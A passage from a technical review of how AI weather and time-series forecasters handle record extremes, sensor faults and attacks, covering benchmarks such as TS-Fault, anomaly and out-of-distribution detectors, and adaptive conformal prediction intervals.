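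Selecting days by their outcome can produce the same pattern without any cap. Suppose the temperature two days ahead has a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, given everything a model could know, and the record is 39 °C. The days that break the record average 39.9 °C, so a model that correctly predicts the mean is on average 3.9 °C too low on those days, and 5.6 °C too low on days above 41 °C. A model that always predicted 39 °C would do much better on both sets of days, but would be 3 °C too warm on average across all days. The three AI models are trained to minimise average error, which pulls their forecasts towards the mean or the median, whereas HRES simulates one possible future.

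Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, examined how much this matters. Zhongwei Zhang was also first author on the record study, and he works at the same institute as Tobias Biegert, the first author on this one. They used forecasts for 2022 from 1 to 10 days ahead. The miss rate is the share of records that a model failed to forecast, and the false-alarm ratio is the share of forecast records that did not occur.

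| | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat: misses / false alarms | 47% / 65% | 70% / 50% | 73% / 29% |
| Cold: misses / false alarms | 49% / 46% | 70% / 37% | 65% / 22% |
| Wind: misses / false alarms | 62% / 62% | 91% / 68% | 90% / 36% |

HRES had the lowest squared error on record days, but measuring only those days ignores false alarms. The AI models did better at longer lead times on a weighted error that also counts false alarms, though it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. Biegert and colleagues separated the information in the forecasts from their calibration and found that the models differed little in information, except that Pangu-Weather had the least. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast and Fuxi were the most informative in most settings after every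 model was statistically recalibrated. Someone who issues flood or heat warnings may reasonably prefer HRES's many false alarms to Aurora's many misses.

The difference between a mean and a single simulated future does not fully explain why HRES had the lowest error on record days. If HRES were the correct mean plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C, its mean squared error on those days would be 4 °C² higher than the mean's, because the noise would move the forecast away from the outcome as often as towards it. Overprediction helps to explain the result for heat, since HRES forecast 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred. But it forecast about the right number of cold and wind records and still had the lowest error. HRES may have had better information at short lead times, and it may share local detail with the data used as the truth, which came from ECMWF's own system.

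One test in the record study did count false alarms. The team varied the threshold for forecasting a record, and HRES did better than GraphCast at every threshold. However, they checked HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis and GraphCast against ERA5. The operational analysis contained six times as many wind records as ERA5, which makes a forecast of a wind record more likely to be correct. The two datasets contained similar numbers of heat records, so HRES's advantage on heat is more convincing.

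### Ensembles and the choice of truth

Comparing one ensemble with another avoids comparing a mean with a single simulation. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared the operational versions of GenCast and FGN with ECMWF's ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's Brier score for record heat was 21% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and FGN's was 24% lower. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 11% to 21% for GenCast and 9% to 17% for FGN.

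These figures use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, and the AI models had the better score at noon. The two data sets also differ in which events count as records. ERA5 has 622,799 for the year and the operational analysis has 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. Each AI model tends to score best on the data it was tuned to.

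Weather stations provide a more independent check. FGN's Brier score for records, measured against 5,778 stations, was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. But half of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, found that seven AI models had errors 15% to 45% larger against Indian weather stations than against ERA5. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a station measures one spot and a grid cell covers hundreds of square kilometres.

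AI models can forecast local heat records when they output a probability distribution. Wessel and colleagues cover only one year and one variable, though, and their result does not extend to cyclone winds or extreme rain.

### What counts as unfamiliar

The failure on Category 5 cyclones and the success on record heat are compatible, because a local record may still resemble conditions in the training data. A January temperature of 18 °C may be unprecedented in one town but ordinary in another, or in the same town in April, so a global weather model has been trained on many similar examples. The cyclone experiment, by contrast, removed strong tropical storms everywhere from the training data, and performance partly recovered when storms from another ocean were restored.

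Under a stricter mathematical definition, a state is unfamiliar if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training states. With many variables, almost every new state lies outside the hull, including ordinary weather. Zhang and colleagues therefore require at least one variable to exceed its local range. That rule is easy to check, but it misses new combinations of familiar values and counts the town's warm January as unfamiliar.

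Overlap between training and test data makes the question harder to answer. Biegert and colleagues note that Aurora was trained on data from 2018 to 2020, after the period that defines the records, so its training data already included some record-breaking events. The operational version of GraphCast in the record study was fine-tuned on analyses from 2016 to 2021, and its test data included 2020. This overlap should have favoured GraphCast, which makes HRES's better results harder to dismiss.

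It is often unclear whether a public series is new to a pretrained forecaster. A model trained in 2025 on public electricity data may have the lockdowns in its training set, so testing it on the spring of 2020 would measure memorization as well as adaptation. Holding out one country's data would not solve this if the training set included its neighbours in the same weeks.

Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, argue that these models' training sets are so large and varied that nobody can say clearly what would count as a distribution shift. They propose testing the models' behaviour directly by generating artificial series from a known rule, changing one setting of the rule while keeping the random noise the same, and checking whether the forecast changes accordingly. They applied this test to Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, using 200 past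 steps to forecast the next 200.

Both models reproduced the wavelength of a noisy sine wave at every setting. They failed most clearly on a repeating series that rises by 1 at each step for a fixed number of steps, then falls by 1 at each step for the same number. TimesFM-2.5 failed to reproduce the pattern when each stretch lasted 25 steps, although the window contained eight stretches. Chronos-2 failed at 50 steps, with four stretches in the window. At 100 steps, the window contains only one rise and one fall, so no forecaster could be sure that the pattern repeats.

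Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence, but this finding is doubtful. One of their series follows x(t+1) = β·x(t) plus noise, for which the best forecast h steps ahead is β^h·x(t). With β = 0.6 and a last value of 2, the best forecasts are 1.2, 0.72 and 0.43, falling smoothly towards zero. The models' forecasts were indeed close to zero in all but the most persistent case. The team estimated β from these smooth forecasts as if they were noisy series, which made the estimates too high. As with HRES and the AI weather models, the comparison is between an average of possible futures and a single future. Applying the same statistic to sampled futures would be a fairer test.

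### Correcting and retraining

The cheapest remedy leaves the forecaster alone and corrects its output. Weather services do this routinely. Wessel and colleagues fitted such a correction to ECMWF's ensemble for each grid cell, using forecasts from 2018 and 2019:

mean = a + b·m + a seasonal term

variance = γ + δ·s²

where m and s² are the ensemble's mean and variance. Applied to 2022, it reduced the CRPS at three days by 14%, against 17% for GenCast and 25% for FGN. The share of heat records above every member fell to between 9% and 16%, as low as for the AI models. Much of the physics-based ensemble's trouble with records was thus a bias and a spread that two years of past errors were enough to correct. The correction then went too far and forecast about 40% more records than occurred, and over Africa it barely helped.

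An operator can also update a correction c after every outcome:

c ← c + α·(y − ŷ)

where ŷ already includes c. If demand jumps by 20 kWh, the error left after n updates is 20·(1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, that is 7 kWh after ten updates, and with α = 0.5 it is almost nothing. But the faster version also follows noise. If ordinary errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 kWh, the correction itself wanders with a standard deviation of 1.1 kWh for α = 0.1 and 2.9 for α = 0.5. No single setting suits both quiet periods and sudden breaks. Fast updating also lets false readings alter the forecaster, as poisoned training data would.

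When the relation between a model's inputs and its target changes, the model must be retrained, because correcting the level of its forecasts is not enough. Retraining requires examples, and a month of lockdown contains only four Mondays. A model that fits those Mondays well will be wrong again when offices reopen. If nothing comparable has happened yet, there are no examples to retrain on, and giving rare events more weight in the loss does not help.

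Simulation can supply the missing examples. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would turn it into a storm like Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm followed a similar track to Sandy's, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. The method is similar to the attacks on GenCast, though its purpose is different, and it raises the same doubt about whether the real atmosphere would respond as the model does. If it would not, training on such storms would pass that model's errors on to the forecasting model. Sun and colleagues prefer extreme storms from physics-based simulations for this reason, though nobody has yet settled how to place them realistically in the global circulation.

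Another common proposal is to add physical laws to the network, but the cyclone experiment gives some reason for caution. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of the pressure difference balances the forces from the rotating wind. FourCastNet's storms violated this balance near the centre whether or not the network had trained on strong storms, so the violation does not explain why only one group failed. Hybrid models, which keep the equations of motion and learn the rest, might extrapolate better. Zhang and colleagues recommend developing them and, in the meantime, running physics-based and AI models side by side, but they did not test a hybrid on the records.

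## Faulty sensors and corrupted histories

A forecasting model's input can be wrong even without an attack or a change in conditions. Sensors freeze, drift and stop reporting. Researchers often test models against such errors by adding independent random noise to every reading or deleting readings at random, which is easy to do but resembles few real faults.

### Why random noise is a poor test

Suppose a forecaster bases the level of its demand forecast for tomorrow on the average of the last 24 hourly readings. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 kWh in each reading typically moves that average by 5/√24, or about 1 kWh, because most of the errors cancel. If the meter has drifted so that every reading is 5 kWh too high, the average is also 5 kWh too high.

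Unlike noise, which adds variation to a series, a frozen meter removes it by repeating a value that was once correct. If demand cycles between 40 and 60 kWh and the meter freezes at the peak, it reports 60 throughout the next day. Every reading is in range, but the 24-hour average rises by 10 kWh and the daily cycle disappears.

The arrangement of missing readings matters as much as their number. If one hour is missing from the same cycle, filling it with a straight line between the neighbouring readings gives an error of at most 0.34 kWh. If 12 hours are missing from just after the peak and the system fills the gap by repeating the last valid reading, as is common, the record is 20 kWh too high by the end of the gap.

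Faults also share causes with the events that operators most need to forecast. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, give the example of Winter Storm Uri, which brought Texas record heating demand, frozen power plants and correlated sensor outages in February 2021. They also dismiss adversarial perturbations as physically meaningless, which goes a little too far, because a forecaster that withstood every change of up to 5 kWh per reading would also withstand a 5 kWh drift. But real faults can be much larger than the changes allowed in most attack studies. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, cite reports of aerospace sensors with a constant bias of 1.2% to 60% of the nominal value.

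### How TS-Fault corrupts the input

Zhao, Xu and Xue also worked on *TS-Fault*, the largest test of forecasters on structured faults. It has four fault modes:

| Mode | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| I. Time-warped shock | A spike, a decaying burst or a brief shift appears in a series, displaced or stretched in time |
| II. Dependency fracture | Series that normally move together show a shared event with the wrong delays, sizes or directions |
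| III. Regime change with gaps | The trend, seasonal cycle and noise change, and blocks of readings go missing around the change |
| IV. Cascading failure | One sensor drifts, saturates, rounds coarsely or freezes, and its error spreads to related series, which then lose readings |

In the benchmark's terminology, Modes I and II are observation faults, because the process that generates the data stays the same, and Modes III and IV are mechanism faults.

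To create a Mode III fault, they split a series x(t) into a trend, a seasonal cycle and a remainder, alter each part, and add the parts up again to get a new series n(t). They then blend the two:

z(t) = (1 − ω(t))·x(t) + ω(t)·n(t)

Here ω rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the moment of change. Gaps are most likely to start in the middle of this transition and when readings are volatile. In Mode IV, the faulty sensor's error reaches each related series after a delay, multiplied by a gain, and then fades exponentially.

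The designers wanted each fault to land where the forecast depends on the input most. They therefore score every candidate stretch W of the context window:

S(W) = λ₁·S_change + λ₂·S_period + λ₃·S_var + λ₄·S_pred

The first term is high if the series changes behaviour within W, the second if W lies near a peak or trough of the main cycle, and the third if the readings in W vary a lot. The fourth measures how far a reference forecaster's forecast moves when W is hidden from it. The fault then goes into one of the highest-scoring stretches. The benefit of this step is unknown, because a stretch that matters to the reference forecaster may matter less to another model, and the published results don't compare this placement with random placement.

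The experiment covered 21 forecasters, from simple statistical rules to pretrained models, on six data sets of electricity transformer readings, electricity consumption and weather. Each fault mode had five levels of difficulty, which made 120 combinations of data set, mode and level, with 20 pairs of windows for each. Each pair contained 336 clean steps and the same steps with a fault. The forecaster predicted the next 96 steps from each window, and the team scored both forecasts against the same true values.

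### The headline results

Modes I and II did little harm. The median increase in squared error was at most 18% for any forecaster, and no combination of forecaster, data set and level showed a tenfold increase. Mode III produced a tenfold increase in 537 of 625 combinations, and Mode IV in 347.

The table lists some of the forecasters. The two error columns show mean squared errors, and the ratio is an average over the six data sets. Rank 1 is the best of 21.

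| Forecaster | Clean error | Error with faults | Average ratio | Rank by error with faults | Rank by median relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 | 1 | 3 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 | 2 | 2 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 | 4 | 7 |
| FEDformer | 1.072 | 24.3 | 23 | 6 | 5 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 | 11 | 21 |
| Last value repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 18 | 4 |
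| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 19 | 10 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 20 | 18 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512 | 21 | 17 |

Errors hardly changed for the recurrent networks LSTM and GRU. The three pretrained forecasters had the highest ratios. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained forecasters are also vulnerable to deliberate changes.

*TS-Fault* reports a rank correlation of −0.544 between the forecasters' clean error and their median relative increase in error. This measure runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, so the forecasters that were most accurate on clean data tended to have the largest relative increases in error.

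### The size of the faults

A forecast that repeats the last value depends on a single reading, so its error reflects how much the faults changed that reading. In Modes I and II, the median increase in this error was 0%, so the fault usually did not change the last reading. In Mode III, the median increase was about 27,400%, which is 275 times the clean error of about 1.24. If the data have a variance of 1, as the clean error suggests, the last reading must have been wrong by about √(275 × 1.24), or 18 standard deviations. For a customer who averages 50 kWh with a standard deviation of 5, that is an error of about 92 kWh. Even at the lowest level of difficulty, the figures imply errors of nearly 5 standard deviations in Modes III and IV.

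The gap between observation faults and mechanism faults therefore depends partly on their size and position. A Mode III fault continues to the end of the window, where most forecasters are sensitive, while Modes I and II mostly disturb a stretch that ends earlier. A spike of 18 standard deviations in the last reading would count as an observation fault, but it would ruin the repeated-value forecast just as badly.

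### What counts as a good response

Mode III leaves the true future unchanged, so it does not test how forecasters handle real changes, such as a lockdown or a new workshop. Suppose a customer's readings climb from 50 to 70 kWh over the last day of the window. If the customer has opened a workshop, the right forecast is about 70. *TS-Fault* would score the forecast against a future of about 50, so a forecaster that adapts quickly to real changes would do badly. The window may contain nothing that distinguishes a real change from a sensor fault.

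Forecasters that respond little to their input thus do well on the benchmark. One that always predicted the training average would have a ratio of exactly 1, better than all 21 models. LSTM and GRU are more useful than such a forecaster, since their errors with faults were still below 0.8, while its error should be about 1.

The team attributes the recurrent networks' stability to the hidden state, which they say dilutes a fault by smoothing over many readings. But dilution would shrink large and small faults by the same proportion, so the error should still grow with difficulty. It grew 23-fold for the repeated value but only from 0.77 to 0.79 for LSTM. A likelier explanation is that recurrent networks pass their inputs through functions with a fixed maximum and minimum, so a reading 18 standard deviations too high has little more effect than one 5 too high. If this is right, their advantage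 should be much smaller for modest faults.

Instance normalisation does the opposite, because it makes the forecast follow the level and spread of the window, whether or not they are genuine.

### Ratios, means and medians

The negative correlation partly results from how the measure is calculated. If a fault added the same amount to every forecaster's error, dividing by the clean error would rank the most accurate forecaster last. Faults raised the errors of N-BEATS and FEDformer by similar amounts, 21 and 23 respectively. N-BEATS was more accurate both with and without faults, yet its ratio was more than twice as high.

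The correlation with the clean ranking is −0.48 if the average ratio is used instead of the median increase, and +0.05 if the mean error with faults is used. The results therefore support the view that clean accuracy does not predict a forecaster's error under very large faults, but they do not show that accurate forecasters end up with larger errors than inaccurate ones.

The median is also flawed, because a few intermediate cases can decide the ranking. Half of the tests come from Modes I and II, where almost nothing happened, and the other half come from modes where errors often grew very large, so the median falls near the boundary between the two groups. This is probably why repeating the last value ranks fourth by the median and eighteenth by the mean.

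The ratios exaggerate a real weakness in the pretrained forecasters. The ratio for TimesFM is five times that of the repeated value, but its squared error with faults is only 26% higher. TimesFM's ratio on the electricity consumption data set is 2,090, and without that data set its average would be 248. Its clean error on those data was only about 0.1, which would be artificially low if this public data set was in its training data. Still, all three pretrained models did worse than repeating a badly wrong reading, perhaps because they continued a false trend.

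### Tests with milder faults

Windmann and colleagues tested seven forecasters on data about air quality, a wind turbine, electricity transformers and road traffic. They also left the true future values unchanged, but their faults were much smaller. A drifting sensor was wrong by at most 0.75 standard deviations, a frozen one could stay stuck for almost the whole window, and a gap in all channels could cover half of it. Most faults affected no more than half of the channels. For each forecaster, they averaged the error over all severities of each kind of fault, then divided the highest average by the error on clean data. The ratios ranged from 1.06 to 1.91.

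Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, had the highest ratios on the transformer and traffic data, at 1.45 and 1.91, but the second lowest on the other two data sets. GRU had the lowest ratios on the transformer and wind data but the fourth lowest on traffic.

The negative link between clean accuracy and relative robustness appears here too, with a rank correlation between clean error and this ratio, set up as in *TS-Fault*, of −0.57 to −0.32 on three data sets and close to zero on the wind data. But the forecasters' rankings by clean error and by error with faults are positively correlated on all four data sets, from 0.11 to 0.71. With only seven forecasters, none of these figures is precise, but they suggest that choosing an accurate forecaster is still sensible when faults are modest. On the transformer data, four other networks had lower errors on faulty input (0.55 to 0.57) than GRU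 had on clean input (0.664).

The ratios in the same study depend heavily on the task. When the team narrowed the transformer task to six-hour forecasts of oil temperature, the ratios rose to between 5.6 and 7.5. They were high because the clean errors in that easy task were only about 0.02; the errors with faults were still no higher than 0.16.

It also tested instance normalisation by adding it to four forecasters. This lowered the average clean error on the transformer and traffic data, but raised both the ratio and the error under the worst fault on every data set, in all three training runs. With severities weighted towards mild faults, however, normalisation lowered the worst-fault error on the transformer data.

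A year earlier, in *Quantifying Robustness* (2025), Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues compared nine networks on six data sets, with faults in a tenth of the sensors. Missing data did the most harm. Their robustness score is 1 if faults don't worsen the forecast and approaches 0 as the forecast gets worse. DLinear, a simple linear model, had the lowest clean error but the worst score, 0.28, while LSTM and GRU had the best, 0.64 and 0.59. Across the nine networks, the rank correlation between average clean accuracy and average robustness is −0.58, close to the *TS-Fault* figure, although nine networks are too few to rule out chance. This score is also relative to clean error, and for most networks it varied across data sets by almost as much as the gap between DLinear and LSTM.

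In all three benchmarks, accurate forecasters tend to lose more of their accuracy, and recurrent networks usually lose little. The scale of the damage differs by two orders of magnitude across the benchmarks, mainly because the faults they used differ so much in size. None used recorded faults together with the forecasts that followed, so it is unclear which fault sizes are typical in practice.

### Dead sensors and filled gaps

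A faulty sensor can also make forecasts for healthy sensors less accurate. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues, 2026) studies a forecaster that pools information from all of a road network's detectors into a single summary that it uses in every forecast. When a detector stops reporting, the system substitutes that detector's average from the training data. Suppose every road has a rush-hour flow of 300 vehicles, but half of the detectors have failed and been replaced by averages of 200. A pooled average would then be 250, making forecasts for the healthy detectors less accurate.

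On the PEMS03 traffic data, pooling the detectors reduced the error by 42.9% compared with forecasting each one separately. After half of the detectors failed, pooling increased the error on the healthy ones by 7.4%. Training the network to estimate a failed detector's internal representation from the working ones kept the reduction at 42.0%. This method requires knowing which detectors have failed, which is easy when a detector goes silent but harder when it freezes and keeps sending plausible readings.

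Filling gaps before forecasting is the more common approach, and it has mixed results. *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values* (2025) tested forecasters on another traffic data set with 40% of the readings removed. Filling the gaps with a neural network raised the mean absolute error of one forecaster, TimeXer, from 0.125 to 0.135 but lowered DLinear's from 0.156 to 0.148. *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach for Irregularly-Sampled Multivariate Time-Series Modeling* (2025) found that larger errors in the filled values were associated with larger forecasting errors. A forecaster that receives no record of which values were missing treats the estimates as measurements.

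## Detecting attacked or unfamiliar inputs

An operator who cannot block bad readings can still try to detect them. Most detectors reduce each window of readings to one number, an anomaly score, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

### What the alarms measure

The simplest score is the gap between a forecast and the reading that later arrives. If the forecast was 60 kWh with a typical error of 3 kWh, a reading of 72 kWh is four typical errors away. With several sensors, the vector of gaps r gives a single score, rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is the covariance of the gaps in normal operation. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, this score follows a chi-square distribution, which gives a threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate. For three sensors and a rate of 0.5%, the threshold is 12.8. A large gap can also mean the reading is right and the forecast is wrong.

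An autoencoder's anomaly score is its reconstruction error. Suppose two neighbouring meters always agree, so the network stores only their average. It rebuilds readings of 50 and 60 as 55 and 55, and the error reveals the mismatch. But it rebuilds 5,000 and 5,000 perfectly, although neither meter has ever reported such a value. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) showed that linear autoencoders can fail in this way and found similar failures in nonlinear ones on tables and images. Reconstruction error can also miss unfamiliar time series. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) trained six autoencoders on different kinds of recordings, and only two had a high reconstruction error when given brain signals from an unrelated task.

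Other detectors compare a simple statistic, such as the variance of the noise, with its normal value. Others use a generative model to assign a probability density to each window and treat windows with low density as suspicious.

Attackers can also target the detector. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evasion attacks, which hide an anomaly, from availability attacks, which cause false alarms. Its detector scores many noisy copies of a window and takes a percentile of the scores. This guarantees, with high probability, that no perturbation below a computed size can change the decision. But by the paper's formula, that size is zero for any series that varies too much between neighbouring steps.

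### A variance test for the weather grid

After attacking GenCast, Imgrund and colleagues calculated how often a statistical test would notice the altered grid. They treat each grid value as the truth plus normally distributed noise with variance σ_b². The attack adds noise with variance ε², so the total becomes σ_b² + ε². The test computes

(n − 1)·s²/σ_b²

where s² is the variance of the n errors on the grid. Without an attack, this follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and an unusually high value raises the alarm.

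The calculation makes several assumptions in the defender's favour. The background error accounts for all natural noise, its variance never changes, and the defender knows that variance exactly. The defender would also need the true state of the atmosphere to compute the errors. These are the detection rates for attacks just strong enough to produce an extreme forecast:

| Attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
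|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The rates in the bottom row are low because the grid has too few points for such a small change in variance to be detected reliably. The sample variance of n independent values has a relative standard error of √(2/n), which is 0.55% for one variable at 65,160 points. A typical wind or temperature attack raises the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08% and so the variance by 0.16%, less than a third of the standard error.

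At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the alarm goes off when the variance is more than 3.09 standard errors above normal. The attack raises the variance by 0.29 standard errors, which increases the chance of an alarm from 0.1% to only 0.26%. For a rain attack that raises the standard deviation by 0.05%, the chance is 0.18%, close to the reported 0.20%. The higher reported rates for wind and temperature are averages over many targets. This test did not limit the noise, so a few difficult targets that needed much more noise probably account for most of the 3%.

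The older methods need far more noise to produce the same forecast. Under the same assumptions, a detection rate of 95% corresponds to a rise of about 1.3% in the standard deviation, 16 times the typical rise for the new attack. Some of the older methods' rates are extrapolated beyond the tested budget.

Pooling all the variables could make the test more sensitive. The reported rates are consistent with a test on one variable, but the attack alters all of them, and each state has more than five million values. If those values were independent, pooling them would cut the standard error to 0.06%, and the test would detect the typical wind attack more than a quarter of the time. But errors at neighbouring points are correlated, so the grid contains far fewer independent values. No one knows the natural variance precisely enough either. A 1% error in σ_b² would be six times as large as the change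 the test has to detect. A test for the spatial pattern of the changes might do better, since the variance doesn't depend on where they are.

### Why likelihood misleads

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a generative model on familiar data and flag any input to which it gives a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely, because the model can give unfamiliar inputs a higher density than familiar ones. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it pictures of house numbers. Encoding a new CIFAR-10 picture took 3.46 bits per value on average, and encoding a house number took 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in a picture, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model gave a typical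 house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Two other types of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher density.

A year later, the same group proposed an explanation based on the difference between density and probability. Suppose a window has 168 readings, each independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so it is highest when every reading is exactly 0. But ‖x‖² is a sum of 168 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 168, with a standard deviation of 18. Nearly all windows therefore lie about √168, or 13, from the centre, in a region called the typical set. A flat window at the centre has a density e⁸⁴ times that of a typical window, but the model would almost never generate one. An alarm based on likelihood would therefore rate a meter frozen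 at its average value as the most normal input possible.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore raise an alarm when the density is unusually low or unusually high:

|−log p(x) − H| > threshold

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over familiar data. In the example, the left side is 84 for the flat window and usually below 20 for ordinary ones, so the test detects the frozen meter. It can still miss other faults, such as a window with one reading of 13 and 167 readings of 0, which looks typical because its ‖x‖² is 169.

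The model in this example is exactly right, so better training would not make its likelihood better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also argues that the model that best describes familiar data is generally not the one that best separates them from unfamiliar data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simpler images receive higher likelihoods, which suggests that smooth or flat series would too.

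Later work on time series confirmed this. Belkhouja and colleagues found that likelihood did no better than any of the other detectors they tried. A related score identified pure random noise almost perfectly, so random noise is a poor test for detectors, as it is for forecasters. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, altered recordings of brain activity from a set of more than 2,300 people and measured how well different scores separated the altered recordings from the originals. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and values near 0 mean the ranking is reversed.

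| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Slight smoothing | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.822 |
| Wrong sampling rate (double) | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| Two of 19 channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.754 |

The model gave its highest likelihoods to completely flat recordings. SITN, a newer method from *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), runs a generative model backwards to turn the input into noise, then checks whether that noise has the distribution used in training. SITN was the best of the three in all these tests, but slight changes were still harder to detect.

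Bomatter and Gouk also tested whether rejecting the inputs that SITN flagged would improve a classifier's accuracy. The classifier, which labelled recordings as normal or abnormal, was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered data and 67.5% when half of the recordings had the wrong sampling rate. Rejecting the flagged inputs restored accuracy on the rest to 80.7%. But among familiar recordings, SITN was little help in predicting which ones the classifier would get wrong, while the classifier's own confidence was a useful guide. These tests used classifiers rather than forecasters, and the changes to the recordings were not chosen to evade SITN.

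### A pretrained forecaster as a second detector

Operators of physical systems often have an alarm that compares reported sensor readings with predictions from equations for the equipment. An attacker who knows the equations can keep the gap just below the alarm's threshold, much like the alarm-constrained attack on SpaceTime. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) proposes adding TimesFM as a second detector. TimesFM predicts each sensor's next reading from its recent ones, without training on the equipment, and a chi-square test compares the predictions with the reported readings. False readings that don't trigger the equations-based alarm may still differ enough from TimesFM's predictions to fail this test.

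Anand and colleagues tested this in two simulations, a mass on a spring and a power grid with 34 measurements. The stealthy attacks did not trigger the equations-based alarm more often than usual, but the TimesFM alarm detected them, including in all ten trials on the power grid. Its false-alarm rate on the power grid was somewhat higher than intended, which they attribute to the short clean period used to calibrate it.

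Other experiments tested replay attacks, in which the attacker records readings and plays them back in a loop. TimesFM kept raising alarms, while the other detector soon stopped. The spring experiment is hard to interpret because the recording lasted 21 steps, close to the spring's natural period of 20.9, so the replayed readings should have been almost identical to the true ones at first.

These attackers did not know about TimesFM. In a smaller test with one sensor, the attacker could query TimesFM and tried to evade both detectors. The resulting error in the operator's estimate of the system's state fell from 0.637 to 0.007. This is encouraging, but the attacker made only 20 rounds of improvements, starting from an attack designed for the other detector. A real attacker could also use TimesFM's public weights to run PGD, which is very effective against its forecasts. The attacker also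 controls the readings TimesFM predicts from, so a slow drift in the false readings could shift the predictions with them and keep the gap between the two small.

### Do forecast intervals widen?

If a forecaster's prediction interval widened whenever conditions became unfamiliar, it would serve as a warning. A probabilistic forecaster computes its interval from the input, but it learns to do this only from familiar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that pretrained forecasters were better calibrated than the baseline models and neither systematically overconfident nor underconfident. That result is an average, though, and *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses daily bike rentals to show that the intervals of Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 can be unreliable for long stretches even when their overall coverage is right.

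Split conformal prediction can guarantee how often a prediction interval contains the outcome, whatever the forecasting model. It sets the interval's width from the model's errors on held-out data. Suppose an operator has 99 such errors, and the 90th smallest is 8 kWh. The interval for the next hour is the forecast plus or minus 8 kWh. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts the outcome inside the interval.

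The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new data is equally probable. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) notes that electricity demand violates this through seasons, sudden weather changes, varying volatility and recurring regimes. A fixed interval does not widen when conditions change, so if normally distributed errors double in size, the coverage of a 90% interval falls to 59%. In Vietnamese university admissions, coverage fell from 89.3% to 74.6% after the rules changed (*Do Machine Learning Ensembles Beat Published Quotas?*, 2026).

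Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the interval after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ·(α − err(t))

Here α is the intended miss rate, err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and α(t) is the miss rate used to set the next interval. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which widens the interval, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Whatever the data do, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

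(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(T·γ)

which is 181/T if α(1) is also 0.1. Over a year of hourly forecasts, the miss rate must therefore be between about 8% and 12%. Over a single week, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

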